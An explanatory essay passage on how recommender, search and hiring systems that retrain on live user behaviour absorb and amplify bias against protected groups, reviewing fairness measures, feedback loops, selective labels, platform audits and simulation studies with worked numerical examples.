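# Bias learned from users: how systems that keep learning from live behaviour absorb it, and whether fairness constraints and audits reduce it

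## How systems learn from their users, and what counts as bias

Recommender systems, search engines, advertising platforms and hiring tools choose a few items to show each person from a stock too large to show in full. Most use a machine-learning model, a program that learns from examples of past behaviour to predict new behaviour. Many services keep updating the model after launch with interaction data, the record of what people did with what the system showed them (clicks, ratings, messages, purchases, hiring decisions). A system updated in this way is called a continually learning system.

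This keeps a service current, but the model also learns users' habits directly, including bad ones. The concern is greatest for protected groups, meaning people who share a trait, such as sex, race or age, for which the law forbids or limits unequal treatment. A model can become biased against these groups without anyone writing a rule against them. If users pass over older applicants, or if the system rarely showed them, the next version of the model learns from a record in which older applicants did badly.

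### One update from start to finish

LinkedIn, the professional network, recommends jobs and has published enough about its systems to put numbers on most of the steps involved. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage process used for both job search and people search. When a member types a query, a retrieval model selects the 1,000 best results. A slower, more thorough ranking model then scores the top 250 and sorts them. For jobs, the ranking model estimates how relevant each posting is to the query and how likely the member is to react in any of five ways, including clicking, applying and dismissing.

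A job's position in the list affects whether a member clicks on it. When Borisyuk and colleagues had their model account for a job's rank, its click predictions improved from 0.670 to 0.710 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Clicks therefore partly reflect the order the system itself chose.

Next the service logs the reaction as a label, the answer the model should have predicted. Engineers must decide which reactions count. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching*, gave a job the label 1 if the member applied and 0 if the member skipped or dismissed it. They reasoned that people weigh their qualifications and career plans before applying, while a click may show only passing interest. Applications were 16 times rarer than skips or clicks, so they balanced one model's training data at one positive example for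 each negative. Borisyuk and colleagues, at the same company, kept clicks as a target and gave them the same training weight as applications.

In the last step, the refit, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model so that jobs with the label 1 would have scored higher and jobs with the label 0 lower. Engineers put the adjusted model into service, it ranks the jobs that the next members see, and their reactions become the next labels. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) describes this cycle as prediction, interaction and retraining, with each step influencing the others. A cycle in which a system's outputs shape the data it next learns from is called a feedback loop.

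Systems that learn from users treat behaviour as a guide to what people want, which is only roughly true. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, tested this assumption in two randomised field experiments with the French public employment service. In their model, job seekers apply whenever they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort, so an application shows that the expected net gain was positive but not how large it was. The best ranking for job seekers would combine how much they would like each job with their chance of getting it. Ranking jobs by predicted applications instead caused a modest loss. This is reassuring on average, but it doesn't show whether behaviour is a worse guide for one group than for another.

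### How often the model changes

In the simplest theoretical setting, the learner updates after every event. Large services come close. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommender at Yandex Music, a streaming service, that groups listening events into sessions over 15 minutes and deploys an updated model every 10 minutes. The median time from a listener's action to a model that reflects it is 45 minutes. *CS3* (2026) reports a cycle of about 30 minutes for another deployed recommender, including a wait for users' reactions, which may come some time after an item is shown.

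Other services update their models daily. LinkedIn trained an earlier ranking model for its Feed, the stream of posts on a member's home page, on three weeks of data and then updated it every day, according to *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). Netflix periodically retrains the model described in *GenPage* (2026) on a long stretch of history. On the days between, it continues training the previous day's version on the newest data plus a sample of older data, so that the model does not lose what it had learned. However, a model that is updated regularly does not necessarily learn from clicks. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, updates one family of models weekly with the results of completed experiments, according to *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (2025).

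The frozen model is at the far end. Engineers train it once on old records and do not update it. It can carry every prejudice in those records, but its current users cannot add to it. A hiring model fitted to old personnel files and never updated may be badly biased, but we cannot learn from it whether systems absorb bias from live use.

Some systems combine the two. Yandex's live model learns its ranking partly by imitating a larger "teacher" model, which engineers trained on a year of listening logs and then froze. A skew in those logs could keep affecting the live model, even though it updates every ten minutes.

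### Where bias can enter

The most obvious source of bias is prejudice in users' behaviour. Suppose recruiters open men's profiles more often than those of equally qualified women. The log then contains more positive labels for men, and a model that fits the log well will rank men higher. Deleting the field for sex does little to prevent this. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and reject it because other features, known as proxies, predict the deleted one. For example, a postcode can indicate race, and attendance at a women's college can indicate sex.

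Bias can also arise without prejudice, because some users supply far more data than others. Fitting a model usually means reducing its average error over all logged events, so a group that produces few events has little effect on the result. Hertel and colleagues acknowledge that highly active members dominate LinkedIn's daily data, but they have so far seen no sign that daily updating makes the Feed worse for less active members. This evidence is useful but narrow because it compares members by activity, not by sex, race or age.

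The last way bias can enter the data is through the system's own selection. Shangguan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, built a model for a LinkedIn feature that suggests other members' profiles to look at. Its retrieval stage finds about 100 candidates, and a ranking stage cuts them to four. Members can click only on those four, a limitation that researchers call the problem of selective labels. The training data pairs each clicked profile with three unclicked ones. Shangguan and colleagues take these first from the profiles that the member saw and ignored, then add random profiles from outside the displayed set if there are too few. A person can therefore enter the data as an example of an unwanted candidate without having appeared on the screen. Shangguan and colleagues acknowledge the selection bias in their logs, and they treat a click as a preference among the displayed profiles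 rather than a judgement of everyone. That interpretation is sensible, but it gives no information about the people the system left out.

### Exploration and exploitation

A system has to show an option to users before it can learn how they respond to it. Exploration means choosing an uncertain option partly to learn about it, while exploitation means choosing the option that looks best on current evidence.

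Imagine that the job service has shown posting A 10,000 times and 5 percent of viewers clicked. It has shown posting B 20 times and nobody clicked. B looks worse, but even if its true click rate were 8 percent, there would be about a 19 percent chance of getting no clicks in 20 showings. A system that only exploits will drop B and never find out if that was a mistake, because only further showings could reveal it. A system that explores will show B another few hundred times. If B really is poor, the people who see it during those showings get a worse posting than A.

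The standard mathematical version of this dilemma is the bandit, named after the slot machine. The learner picks one option at a time and sees only that option's result. Theorists usually score a bandit learner by its regret, which is how much more it loses in total than the best fixed rule available to it would have lost.

### Measuring a difference between groups

Two of the most common measures compare rates of selection. Demographic parity holds when a system selects each group at the same rate:

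P(selected | group A) = P(selected | group B)

Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes the same comparison among people with the same true outcome. In hiring, that means the people who would do the job well:

P(selected | qualified, group A) = P(selected | qualified, group B)

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for 72 interviews. Group A has 60 qualified applicants and group B has 30. The table shows two ways to hand out the interviews.

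| Rule | Group | Qualified applicants | Selected | Qualified among the selected | Selection rate | Share of qualified people selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | A | 60 | 48 | 48 | 48% | 80% |
| Equal opportunity | B | 30 | 24 | 24 | 24% | 80% |
| Demographic parity | A | 60 | 36 | 36 | 36% | 60% |
| Demographic parity | B | 30 | 36 | 30 | 36% | 100% |

Under the equal opportunity rule, a qualified person has the same 80 percent chance of an interview in either group, but group A gets twice as many interviews. Under the parity rule, both groups get the same number, but six unqualified people from group B get interviews while 24 qualified people from group A do not. A rule can satisfy both conditions, for example by selecting 48 people from each group, but then half of those selected from group B would be unqualified.

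Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity for this reason. When the share of qualified people differs between groups, parity rules out even a predictor that selects exactly the qualified people. It also lets a firm choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it selects the same share of each.

Equal opportunity requires the true outcome, which is a greater weakness in systems that learn from users because they usually have a click or a recruiter's decision instead. Suppose group B contains 60 qualified people but past recruiters recognised only 30 of them. The equal opportunity rows of the table would still show 80 percent for both groups, even though the rule now selects only 24 of the 60, or 40 percent. Demographic parity does not use the outcome, so errors in the labels cannot hide a gap in this way.

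Neither measure fits a ranked list very well, because a list also affects how much attention each entry gets. Exposure is the share of showings or attention that a person, item or group receives. Fairness of exposure means that this share is equal or, more commonly, proportional to merit. Better prediction will not ensure this. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, point out that attention is concentrated at the top of a list, so a small difference in score can become a large difference in visibility even when every score is correct. If a page has room for only four profiles, the fifth-best candidate gets no exposure on that page, even if they are almost as good as the fourth.

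Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly, without comparing groups. Under the definition Cynthia Dwork and colleagues gave in 2012, any two people's chances of each outcome may differ by no more than the distance between them on some measure of similarity. Hardt and colleagues note that this measure is difficult to find. The definition doesn't specify, for example, whether a career break makes two otherwise identical applicants less similar, so someone has to decide.

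A fairness constraint builds one of these measures into learning as a limit, for example that selection rates may differ by no more than five percentage points. An audit is a structured test that applies the measures from outside to compare a system's outcomes across groups. Before releasing their job-matching models, Liu and colleagues checked how accurately the final model predicted applications for women and for men, and found similar accuracy. This was worth checking, but it is different from what the measures above assess. If women apply less often for senior posts, an accurate model will predict that and may show them fewer senior posts.

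### From a difference to a judgement

Writers on the subject use "bias" in several ways. *Algorithmic Bias* (Birhane, 2026) uses it for inaccurate, disparate, discriminatory and unjust outcomes. De Pasquale and colleagues distinguish bias from fairness, which is more useful here. They define bias as a learned pattern that does not reflect the world accurately, while fairness concerns how we want a system to behave. A system can therefore reflect the world accurately and still be unfair, if that world is unjust.

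Calling a gap between groups unfair takes an argument beyond measuring it, and the choice of measure is part of that argument. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, connects common fairness criteria to philosophical theories to show the moral choices within them, and finds cases where a constraint meant to help leaves some subgroups significantly worse off. The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a score that American courts consult to judge whether a defendant will reoffend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that both sides' figures were correct. Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, but among those who did not reoffend, Black defendants were much more likely to have received a high score. When groups reoffend at different rates, a score that predicts imperfectly cannot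 equalise both comparisons, except in highly unusual circumstances.

Philosophers also disagree about how much any single measure can show about fairness. The encyclopedia contrasts Brian Hedden, who holds that a fair score must carry the same evidential weight in each group, with Deborah Hellman, who treats unequal ratios of false positives to false negatives only as a sign of possible unfairness that calls for a closer look. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, explains why differences by race or sex get particular scrutiny. Many societies have organised themselves around these traits, so people excluded from one area of life tend to be excluded from others.

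American employment law works more like Hellman's view. Its "80 percent rule" compares selection rates as a ratio, and the equal opportunity rule in the table would fail it because 24 percent is half of 48 percent. But a low ratio leads to an inquiry, in which an employer can still defend the practice as necessary for the job.

People can agree on how much a system's outcomes differ between groups and still disagree about whether the difference is unfair. The retailer Staples offered lower prices on its website in certain postcodes, which were wealthier on average, because its algorithm cut prices wherever a competitor had a shop nearby. Whether such a commercial reason excuses higher prices for people in poorer areas is a moral question that more price data would not answer.

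## How users' prejudices become training labels

A model can predict clicks accurately and still reproduce customers' prejudice. Suppose a service lists equally good electricians from two groups, and customers click on 10 percent of the group A profiles they see but only 8 percent of the group B profiles. The most accurate prediction is then 10 percent for A and 8 percent for B. Engineers who test the model on new clicks will find nothing wrong with it, because customers keep clicking at the same rates. The mistake is to treat the prediction as a measure of each electrician's quality. If the service ranks by predicted clicks and nothing else distinguishes the profiles, every electrician in group A will appear above every electrician in group B.

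Behaviour is only a rough guide to what people value, partly because clicks and views disproportionately capture fast, emotional reactions, as *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) points out. Likes, purchases, star ratings and the ratings people give to chatbots' answers are also only rough guides.

### Quick choices and considered ones

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) argue in *Automating Automaticity* that the amount of prejudice in a label depends on how people made the choice behind it. Psychologists have found that stereotypes and gut reactions work quickly and take some effort to override. Someone who would treat two people alike on reflection may still favour the one from their own group, such as their own race, when choosing in a second or two. Agan and colleagues predict that a model trained on these quick choices, which they call "automatic",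 will be more biased than one trained on deliberate choices, even if the same people made both.

They write the chance that a user clicks on a post as

P(click) = logistic(u × (1 − b × g))

where u is how much the user values the post, g is 1 for an out-group post and 0 for an own-group post, and b is the strength of the bias, which is larger when people choose quickly. The logistic function turns any number into a probability. If u is 1, an own-group post has a 73 percent chance of a click. An equally valued out-group post has a 71 percent chance when b is 0.1 and a 67 percent chance when b is 0.3. The formula behaves as intended only when u is positive, which means a click chance above one half. Below that, it would make out-group posts more popular, and subjects in the team's own experiment chose fewer than a fifth of the films they saw. It is better read as a sketch of the argument than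 as a working model of clicks.

Training can then spread the bias. A model predicts from averages over similar posts and many users, so biased users' habits affect what unbiased users see. Training can also widen the gap between groups, because averaging removes much of the random variation in single posts' click rates but keeps the difference between groups. In a simulation, Agan and colleagues gave own-group posts a click rate one percentage point higher and let rates vary randomly from post to post by much more than that. Their values imply that a random own-group post has a higher actual click rate than a random out-group post about 56 percent of the time, but a higher predicted click rate about 76 percent of the time. This happens in a single round of training, before repeated updates can widen the gap further.

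### The film experiment

Agan and colleagues first tested the prediction online with 981 people whose racial mix roughly matched that of the United States. Each person chose four films from a list of 42, which appeared three at a time, and received a link to watch one of them. Each film appeared beside a real review under an invented name, such as Meredith H. or Darnell P., that signalled the reviewer's race and sex. The researchers assigned the names at random, so neither group's films were better on average.

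They also assigned time pressure at random. Rushed subjects had five minutes, a warning that this was not much time, and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty. The groups differed less in the time they actually took, with the rushed subjects averaging just under four minutes and the others less than six.

A second experiment repeated the procedure with 753 white men. For each experiment, the team trained one model on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, then had both rank films for the same held-out users.

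| Experiment | Condition | Own-group advantage in people's choices | Own-group advantage in the model's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: mixed sample | Unhurried | 1.4 percentage points | 1.0 places |
| 1: mixed sample | Rushed | 3.1 percentage points | 2.7 places |
| 2: white men | Unhurried | 0.8 percentage points (not significant) | 1.9 places |
| 2: white men | Rushed | 0.5 percentage points (not significant) | 3.3 places |

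The first experiment supports the theory. Rushed people favoured recommenders of their own race or sex about twice as much as unhurried people did, and the model trained on their choices did so more strongly still. (The team's regression puts the unhurried figure slightly lower, at 0.9 points, which is not statistically significant.)

The second experiment is harder to interpret. Agan and colleagues take it as evidence that a model, by averaging out noise, can reveal a bias too small to detect in the choices themselves. That could explain why the models favoured the men's own group at all, but not why the model trained on the rushed men's choices was more biased than the other, when those men had shown, if anything, slightly less favouritism. With only one model per condition, chance patterns in the training data might account for the difference. Agan (2025) later registered a larger test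 under the same main title, with two sets of 1,600 white men and a version in which the rushed subjects get only one minute. The registration, last updated in July 2025, lists no results.

A third experiment, with 757 white men, tested what a biased ranking does to the next person's choices. When the films appeared in random order, the men favoured their own group by 0.9 points, which was not significant. When a model trained on the earlier rushed choices set the order, the advantage rose to about 4 points. Agan and colleagues call this a "double penalty", because people see less out-group content and are less likely to choose what they do see.

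### The Facebook audits

Agan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a running service by auditing two parts of Facebook in 2020. News Feed ranks posts, which people react to quickly. People You May Know suggests new friends, which people presumably decide on more slowly. A survey of 300 users supported this assumption, though the overall difference in deliberation was modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

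In the American audit, 662 users shared their screens with an interviewer and went through the first 60 posts in their News Feed. They rated each post from a person on a scale from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"), while the interviewer noted the poster's apparent race. Of these users, 436 also went through 60 friend suggestions and rated how familiar each person was. The team did not tell users that the study was about race, and none of the 50 users it later asked had guessed. The team also recruited about 200 people in India, where it compared Hindus and Muslims instead.

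The table shows how much higher Facebook placed own-group posts or people than out-group ones with the same user rating.

| Country and product | Users | Own-group advantage (places) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, News Feed | 662 | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.6 |
| United States, friend suggestions | 436 | −0.2 | −0.7 to 0.2 |
| India, News Feed | 183 | 1.1 | 0.3 to 1.9 |
| India, friend suggestions | 172 | 0.2 | −0.5 to 0.8 |

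News Feed favoured users' own group in both countries, and the audits detected no such bias in the friend suggestions. Posts from people of the user's own race appeared 1.2 places higher in a list of 60. By comparison, a post that a user rated one standard deviation higher than another appeared only 1.7 places higher, so sharing the user's race was worth about 0.7 of a standard deviation in preference. In the United States, it also raised a post's chance of reaching the top ten by 2.2 percentage points, from about 17 percent. In India, the difference in the top ten was too small to detect.

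The users' own ratings barely differed between groups. If they answered honestly, News Feed was favouring their own group more than they wanted.

### Other explanations for the difference

The audits fit the theory, but the two products differ in more than how quickly people respond to them, and Agan and colleagues could not see what either product learns from. Friend suggestions might depend mainly on shared contacts, for example, in which case how quickly people accept them would matter little. American users had an average of 23 friends in common with the people suggested to them.

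The team also used different measures for posts and friend suggestions. It compared posts that users were equally keen to see, but friend suggestions that users found equally familiar, and someone can recognise a person without wanting them as a friend. However, before any adjustment, the average position of American users' own-race suggestions was 30.4 and that of other suggestions was 30.3, so using familiarity ratings did not hide a gap.

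A more serious rival explanation for the own-race advantage in News Feed is that the ranking favours close friends. If people's closest friends tend to share their race, such a ranking will favour posts from their own race even if nobody clicks in a prejudiced way. Agan and colleagues checked part of this by asking 120 users how they knew each poster. Among posts from people outside the family, the own-race advantage was still about 1.2 places. Relatives therefore can't explain the whole advantage, but close friendships still might.

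The absence of bias in friend suggestions is also less certain than it appears from the main figures. The American sample was young, two-thirds female and nearly 40 percent Asian. When the team reweighted it to match the national population, the estimated bias in friend suggestions became 0.35 places, with a margin of error wide enough to include a bias as large as News Feed's. In India, the estimates for the two products are too imprecise to show a difference between them, at least if we treat the estimates as independent. Both audits examined only the order of the first 60 items, so they would miss any bias in how Facebook chose those items.

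Some evidence concerns the labels more directly. Among the posts that American users most wanted to see, 45 percent came from people of their own race. The figure was 51 percent for the first ten posts that Facebook showed them, and 60 percent for posts that 102 of the users had recently commented on or reacted to. Users' behaviour was therefore more skewed towards their own race than their stated preferences were, as the theory predicts, although they could react only to posts that Facebook had chosen to show them.

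The film experiment is better evidence of what causes the gap than the audits, which are better evidence that the gap exists on a real service. Neither tracked a live model from one update to the next. It is plausible that News Feed learned its bias from users' quick reactions, but the audits cannot establish this.

If the theory is right, a platform could reduce the bias by asking a small sample of users which posts they really want to see, training a second model to predict where clicks differ from those answers, and correcting the ranking accordingly. This wouldn't require recording anyone's race or religion. Where such surveys are impractical, the platform could compare a quick behaviour, such as pausing over a post, with a slower one, such as commenting, and use the difference to estimate the bias. Agan and colleagues offered both ideas as illustrations and did not test them.

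### Stars, thumbs and pay

Another option is to change the question that produces the label. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Tristan Botelho, Sora Jun, Demetrius Humes and Katherine DeCelles studied a platform that matches customers with home-repair workers in the United States and Canada. The study covered 100,759 completed jobs and nearly 70,000 ratings, according to Rice Business' *Thumbs Up*.

The platform originally asked for one to five stars. White workers averaged 4.79 and non-white workers 4.72. Rotman Insights Hub's *When star ratings turn sour* reports that white workers received five stars 86.9 percent of the time, against 83.4 percent for non-white workers. The difference was small, but the platform used average ratings to set each worker's share of the revenue from later jobs. The researchers estimated that non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned.

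Then, without announcing it, the platform replaced the stars with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Ratings were 95.9 percent positive for white workers and 95.4 percent positive for non-white workers, and the racial gap in pay closed. The researchers found no racial difference in pay for the same job among workers who joined after the switch. This is the clearest pay result, because old star ratings could not have affected these workers' earnings.

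The researchers' explanation is that five stars let a satisfied customer mark someone down slightly while still feeling that the rating is good, which thumbs don't allow. This complicates Agan and colleagues' account, because tapping a thumb surely takes no more thought than picking a number of stars, yet it produced less bias. The room a scale leaves for vague judgement may matter as much as the speed of the choice.

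A two-point scale hides small differences of every kind, so it would also conceal a slight difference in the quality of the work. Follow-up experiments addressed this by asking people to rate workers of different races whose performance was equivalent. Participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality gave non-white workers lower ratings on the five-star scale, and the thumbs scale weakened this link. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* also reports that raters with these beliefs treated non-white workers better on the five-star scale when told to consider only whether the work was good or bad. This suggests that the wording of the question accounts for part of the effect. The platform also changed its wording, asking customers whether they would use the contractor again, so the field data cannot separate the effect of the new scale from that of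 the new question.

The study covers male workers on one platform and a pay formula that used ratings directly. The published accounts describe no model retrained on those ratings. Still, the study shows that a service can reduce prejudice in its labels before any model learns from them.

### When a few users supply most of the feedback

A small minority of users usually supplies most of the training data. According to The Week's *How toxic superusers determine what everyone else sees on Facebook*, Matthew Hindman, Nathaniel Lubin and Trevor Davis studied 52 million Facebook users and found that the most active 3 percent produced 52 percent of the likes, shares, reactions and comments. Facebook's ranking system turned these interactions into points for each post.

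This participation skew can lead a model to apply the prejudice of a few people to everyone. In a hypothetical example, 3 percent of customers account for 52 percent of the times the electricians' profiles appear on a screen. These heavy users click on 12 percent of group A profiles and 8 percent of group B profiles, while everyone else clicks on 10 percent of both. A model fitted to the whole log will predict click rates of 11 percent for A and 9 percent for B. If every customer counted equally, the predictions would be 10.1 and 9.9 percent.

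The skew is harmless if heavy users behave like everyone else. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, offers a rare chance to check this because X publishes the ratings and the algorithm. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note publicly only if raters who have disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful.

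Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed about 184 million ratings from 1.3 million people. Roughly 20 percent of the raters gave 80 percent of the ratings. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that the top 1 percent of raters gave 23.1 percent of the ratings and the top 10 percent gave 61.5 percent.

Nudo and colleagues found that the most active raters were substantially more polarised than raters in general, based on the roughly one-tenth of ratings for which they could identify the politics of the original post's author. These raters also kept returning to posts by the same people. The researchers then reran X's published algorithm with some raters removed, and found that the choice of notes shown to the public often depended on a few dozen very active users. X designed this algorithm specifically to stop one political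 side from deciding the outcome, a protection that ordinary recommenders lack.

These studies show that feedback can come from an unrepresentative minority even when millions of people take part. They concern political views and activity, not protected groups, so they are not evidence that heavy users are more racist or sexist than others.

### Why deleting the protected trait is not enough

Deleting race, sex or religion from the data may not remove the bias, because other variables can act as proxies for the deleted trait. How much of the bias survives depends on how well those proxies predict the trait.

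In the electrician example, groups A and B are the same size and have click rates of 10 percent and 8 percent. If the model is given no information related to group, it will predict 9 percent for everyone and the gap will disappear. But if it is given one feature, such as a particular postcode area, that applies to 90 percent of group B and 10 percent of group A, much of the gap returns. Nine in ten electricians with that feature belong to B, so the model predicts 8.2 percent for them and 9.8 percent for the rest. Its average prediction is then 9.64 percent for A and 8.36 percent for B, which preserves about two-thirds of the original gap without data on anyone's group. If the service ranks by these predictions alone, the lower half of the list will contain 90 percent of group B and the 10 percent of group A that shares the postcode.

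Real systems have many more features. Agan and colleagues gave race and sex directly to the models in their film experiment, but they point out that leaving out those two features would not prevent disparities if education, location or language varied with race. On Facebook in India, interviewers could tell a Hindu user from a Muslim one by name alone.

Ordinary writing can also act as a proxy for traits such as age and race. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, collected 10,000 posts from 1,000 people on X whose age, race and other traits they knew from a survey. They asked three large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, to recommend 10 posts at a time from pools of 100. Even when the models saw only the text, they over-represented authors aged 65 and over by 3.5 percentage points and under-represented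 Black authors by 1.6 to 2.7 points, depending on the model.

Topic helps explain the differences by age. All three models favoured posts about news and social issues, which made up 49 percent of the posts by people over 65 and 15 percent of those by people under 25. But adjusting for topic, length, tone and the other features that Pagan and colleagues measured shrank the typical difference between groups by only about a third. Removing every known proxy could therefore leave much of the gap in place.

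These language models had not learned from clicks on the posts, so the experiment is evidence about proxies, not about learning from live behaviour. When the researchers added likes, reposts and follower counts, which reflect users' past behaviour, the differences between groups generally widened. Then adding each author's actual race, age and sex changed little, because the text and those counts already contained most of the information that affected the ranking.

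Deleting the trait from all of a company's records can also make bias harder to detect, because every group measure described earlier, including demographic parity and equal opportunity, requires data on who belongs to which group. Most of the bias may remain after the company has lost the data it needs to detect it.

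## How selective feedback and retraining widen a gap

Once a model has learned users' prejudices, its outputs affect the data it learns from next. The gap between groups may then grow, persist or shrink, depending largely on how the service counts clicks and whether it ever gets data about the people it passed over.

### Selective labels

The problem of selective labels affects hiring and lending as well as recommenders, which record clicks only on what they displayed. An employer learns how well someone does a job only after hiring them, and a lender sees repayments only from people who received a loan.

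Selective labels make overestimates easier to correct than underestimates. Suppose an employer hires from any group whose estimated success rate is at least 50 percent. In both group A and group B, 60 percent of applicants would do well, but the first model estimates 75 percent for A and 45 percent for B, so it is wrong by 15 points for each group. The employer hires only from A, sees that 60 percent of these people do well, and retrains the model, which lowers the estimate for A to 60 percent. Because nobody from B is hired, the employer gets no data on how they would do, and the estimate for B stays at 45 percent however often the model is retrained.

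Testing the model on new outcomes won't reveal the problem, because those outcomes also come only from A. To find it, the employer would have to hire some people the model rated too low, which is a form of exploration. Filling in the missing labels with guesses, as LinkedIn does for some profiles that members never saw, can make the problem worse.

### How a small difference compounds

A gap can also grow when a service keeps showing both groups. Suppose it first shows profiles from groups A and B 10,000 times each, and users click on 10 percent of A's showings and 9 percent of B's. A gets 1,000 clicks and B gets 900. The service must then divide the next 20,000 showings between them.

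If it divides them in proportion to the last round's clicks, B gets 9,474 showings, or 47.4 percent. Users behave exactly as before, but 9 percent of this smaller number is only 853 clicks, while A now gets 1,053. The ratio of B's clicks to A's has fallen from 0.9 to 0.81, and it shrinks by the same factor every time:

B's exposure ÷ A's exposure after n rounds = 0.9ⁿ

If the service uses the click rate instead, it divides each group's clicks by its showings. B's rate is 9 percent whether B had 10,000 showings or 1,000, so B's share of exposure stays at 9/19.

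The table also includes a service that counts every click since launch.

| Rounds completed | B's share, by last round's clicks | B's share, by all clicks since launch | B's share, by click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| 5 | 37% | 44% | 47% |
| 10 | 26% | 42% | 47% |
| 20 | 11% | 41% | 47% |

Counting clicks rewards A twice, because users click on its profiles more often and because the service showed them more. The original difference therefore compounds. Keeping old clicks in the count slows this, but the gap still widens. Using the click rate instead carries the original difference from round to round without adding to it. The result may still be unfair, since users may click less on B out of prejudice.

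Models that predict the chance of a click work more like the click-rate rule, but they often use features such as total likes or follower counts, which depend on past exposure and can bring the compounding back.

### Five kinds of feedback loop

A system's decisions can change more than exposure. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, identified five kinds of feedback loop and checked their classification against 27 papers. They also simulated each loop on a platform that decides whether to recommend one item, such as a video, to each of 1,000 users. In most of the simulations, users in group 1 were more interested in the item than users in group 2.

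| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | A voice assistant understands non-native speakers poorly, so they stop using it | Group 2 shrank from 504 users to 89 |
| Individual | People's real traits or opinions | News recommendations shift a reader's political views | The two groups' interests moved further apart |
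| Feature | What the system records about people | Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score | An initial underestimate of group 2's interest disappeared |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender learns about repayment only from people who got loans | Predictions became accurate quickly for group 1 and slowly for group 2 |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A borrower rated as risky pays more interest, which makes default more likely | Predictions overstated group 1's interest and understated group 2's |

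Selective labels are part of the model loop. In that simulation, a few members of group 2 scored high enough to receive the recommendation, and their reactions gradually improved the model's predictions for the group.

The feature loop shows that feedback can remove bias. The platform at first underestimated group 2's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and accurate new data corrected the error. By contrast, the outcome loop made an initially unbiased model biased. Recommending the item made users more likely to click on it, so the model's click predictions improved while its estimates of interest got worse.

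These results depend heavily on the rules that Pagan and colleagues chose. Group 2 nearly vanished in the sampling simulation because users left when they got no recommendation, and their replacements tended to come from whichever group was already larger. A real service may also have several feedback loops at once, and all five are possible in lending.

### Runaway patrols

Some predictive policing software uses crime records to decide where to send officers, who then add to the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn that contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day, someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends the town's only officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

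When both areas have the same crime rate, the share of patrols settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and early luck, so the system never learns that the rates are equal. With one ball of each colour at the start, every long-run split is equally likely.

In the urn model, when two areas have different crime rates, the one with more crime ends up with all the patrols. If officers find a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B, dividing patrols in proportion to crime would send about 52 percent of them to B. In the model, B's share approaches 100 percent with certainty.

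This may take a very long time. If the urn keeps every ball, the ratio of A's balls to B's halves only when B's total has grown about 2,000-fold. Discarding old records speeds it up, as counting only the last round's clicks did above. Ensign and colleagues ran the model with data from the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents, and gave each ball a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day. Estimates of actual drug use implied that the first area should get 56.7 percent of patrols, but in the simulation it ended up with nearly all of them. Including crimes reported by residents, which don't depend on where officers go, reduced the error but didn't remove it.

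The remedy is to discard more of the crimes found in heavily patrolled areas. If an area gets 90 percent of patrols, the software ignores 90 percent of the crimes officers find there. This has much the same effect as dividing clicks by showings, and it brought the simulated patrols close to the right split. But the model assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they are quicker to record offences in one area, the correction will preserve that bias.

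### Minority users in a film recommender

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, examined differences between men and women. They started with about a million ratings from 6,040 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. Women made up 28 percent of these users and gave a quarter of the ratings. In each of 20 rounds, the researchers trained a recommender, simulated which recommended films users would watch and how they would rate them, and added these simulated ratings to the data. They did this with each of three algorithms.

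The recommendations increasingly favoured films that were already popular. Women's profiles drifted further from their original mix of genres than men's, and moved towards the original average of all users, which mostly reflected men's ratings. The difference between men's and women's recorded tastes shrank sharply. A service that learned from these records would have less information about what women wanted than it had at the start.

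The simulation may exaggerate the effect. Its users chose films by rank in the list rather than by taste, so they could not reject poor recommendations. The women also started with fewer rated films, an average of 144 compared with 174 for men, so the same number of new films would change a woman's profile more.

### Newer simulations

Recent studies test more algorithms over longer periods, and their results are less uniform. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of shopping and music listening, starting from real Amazon and Last.fm records. They tested eight recommenders, retrained each one monthly, and varied the share of users' choices that came from its suggestions, from none to all.

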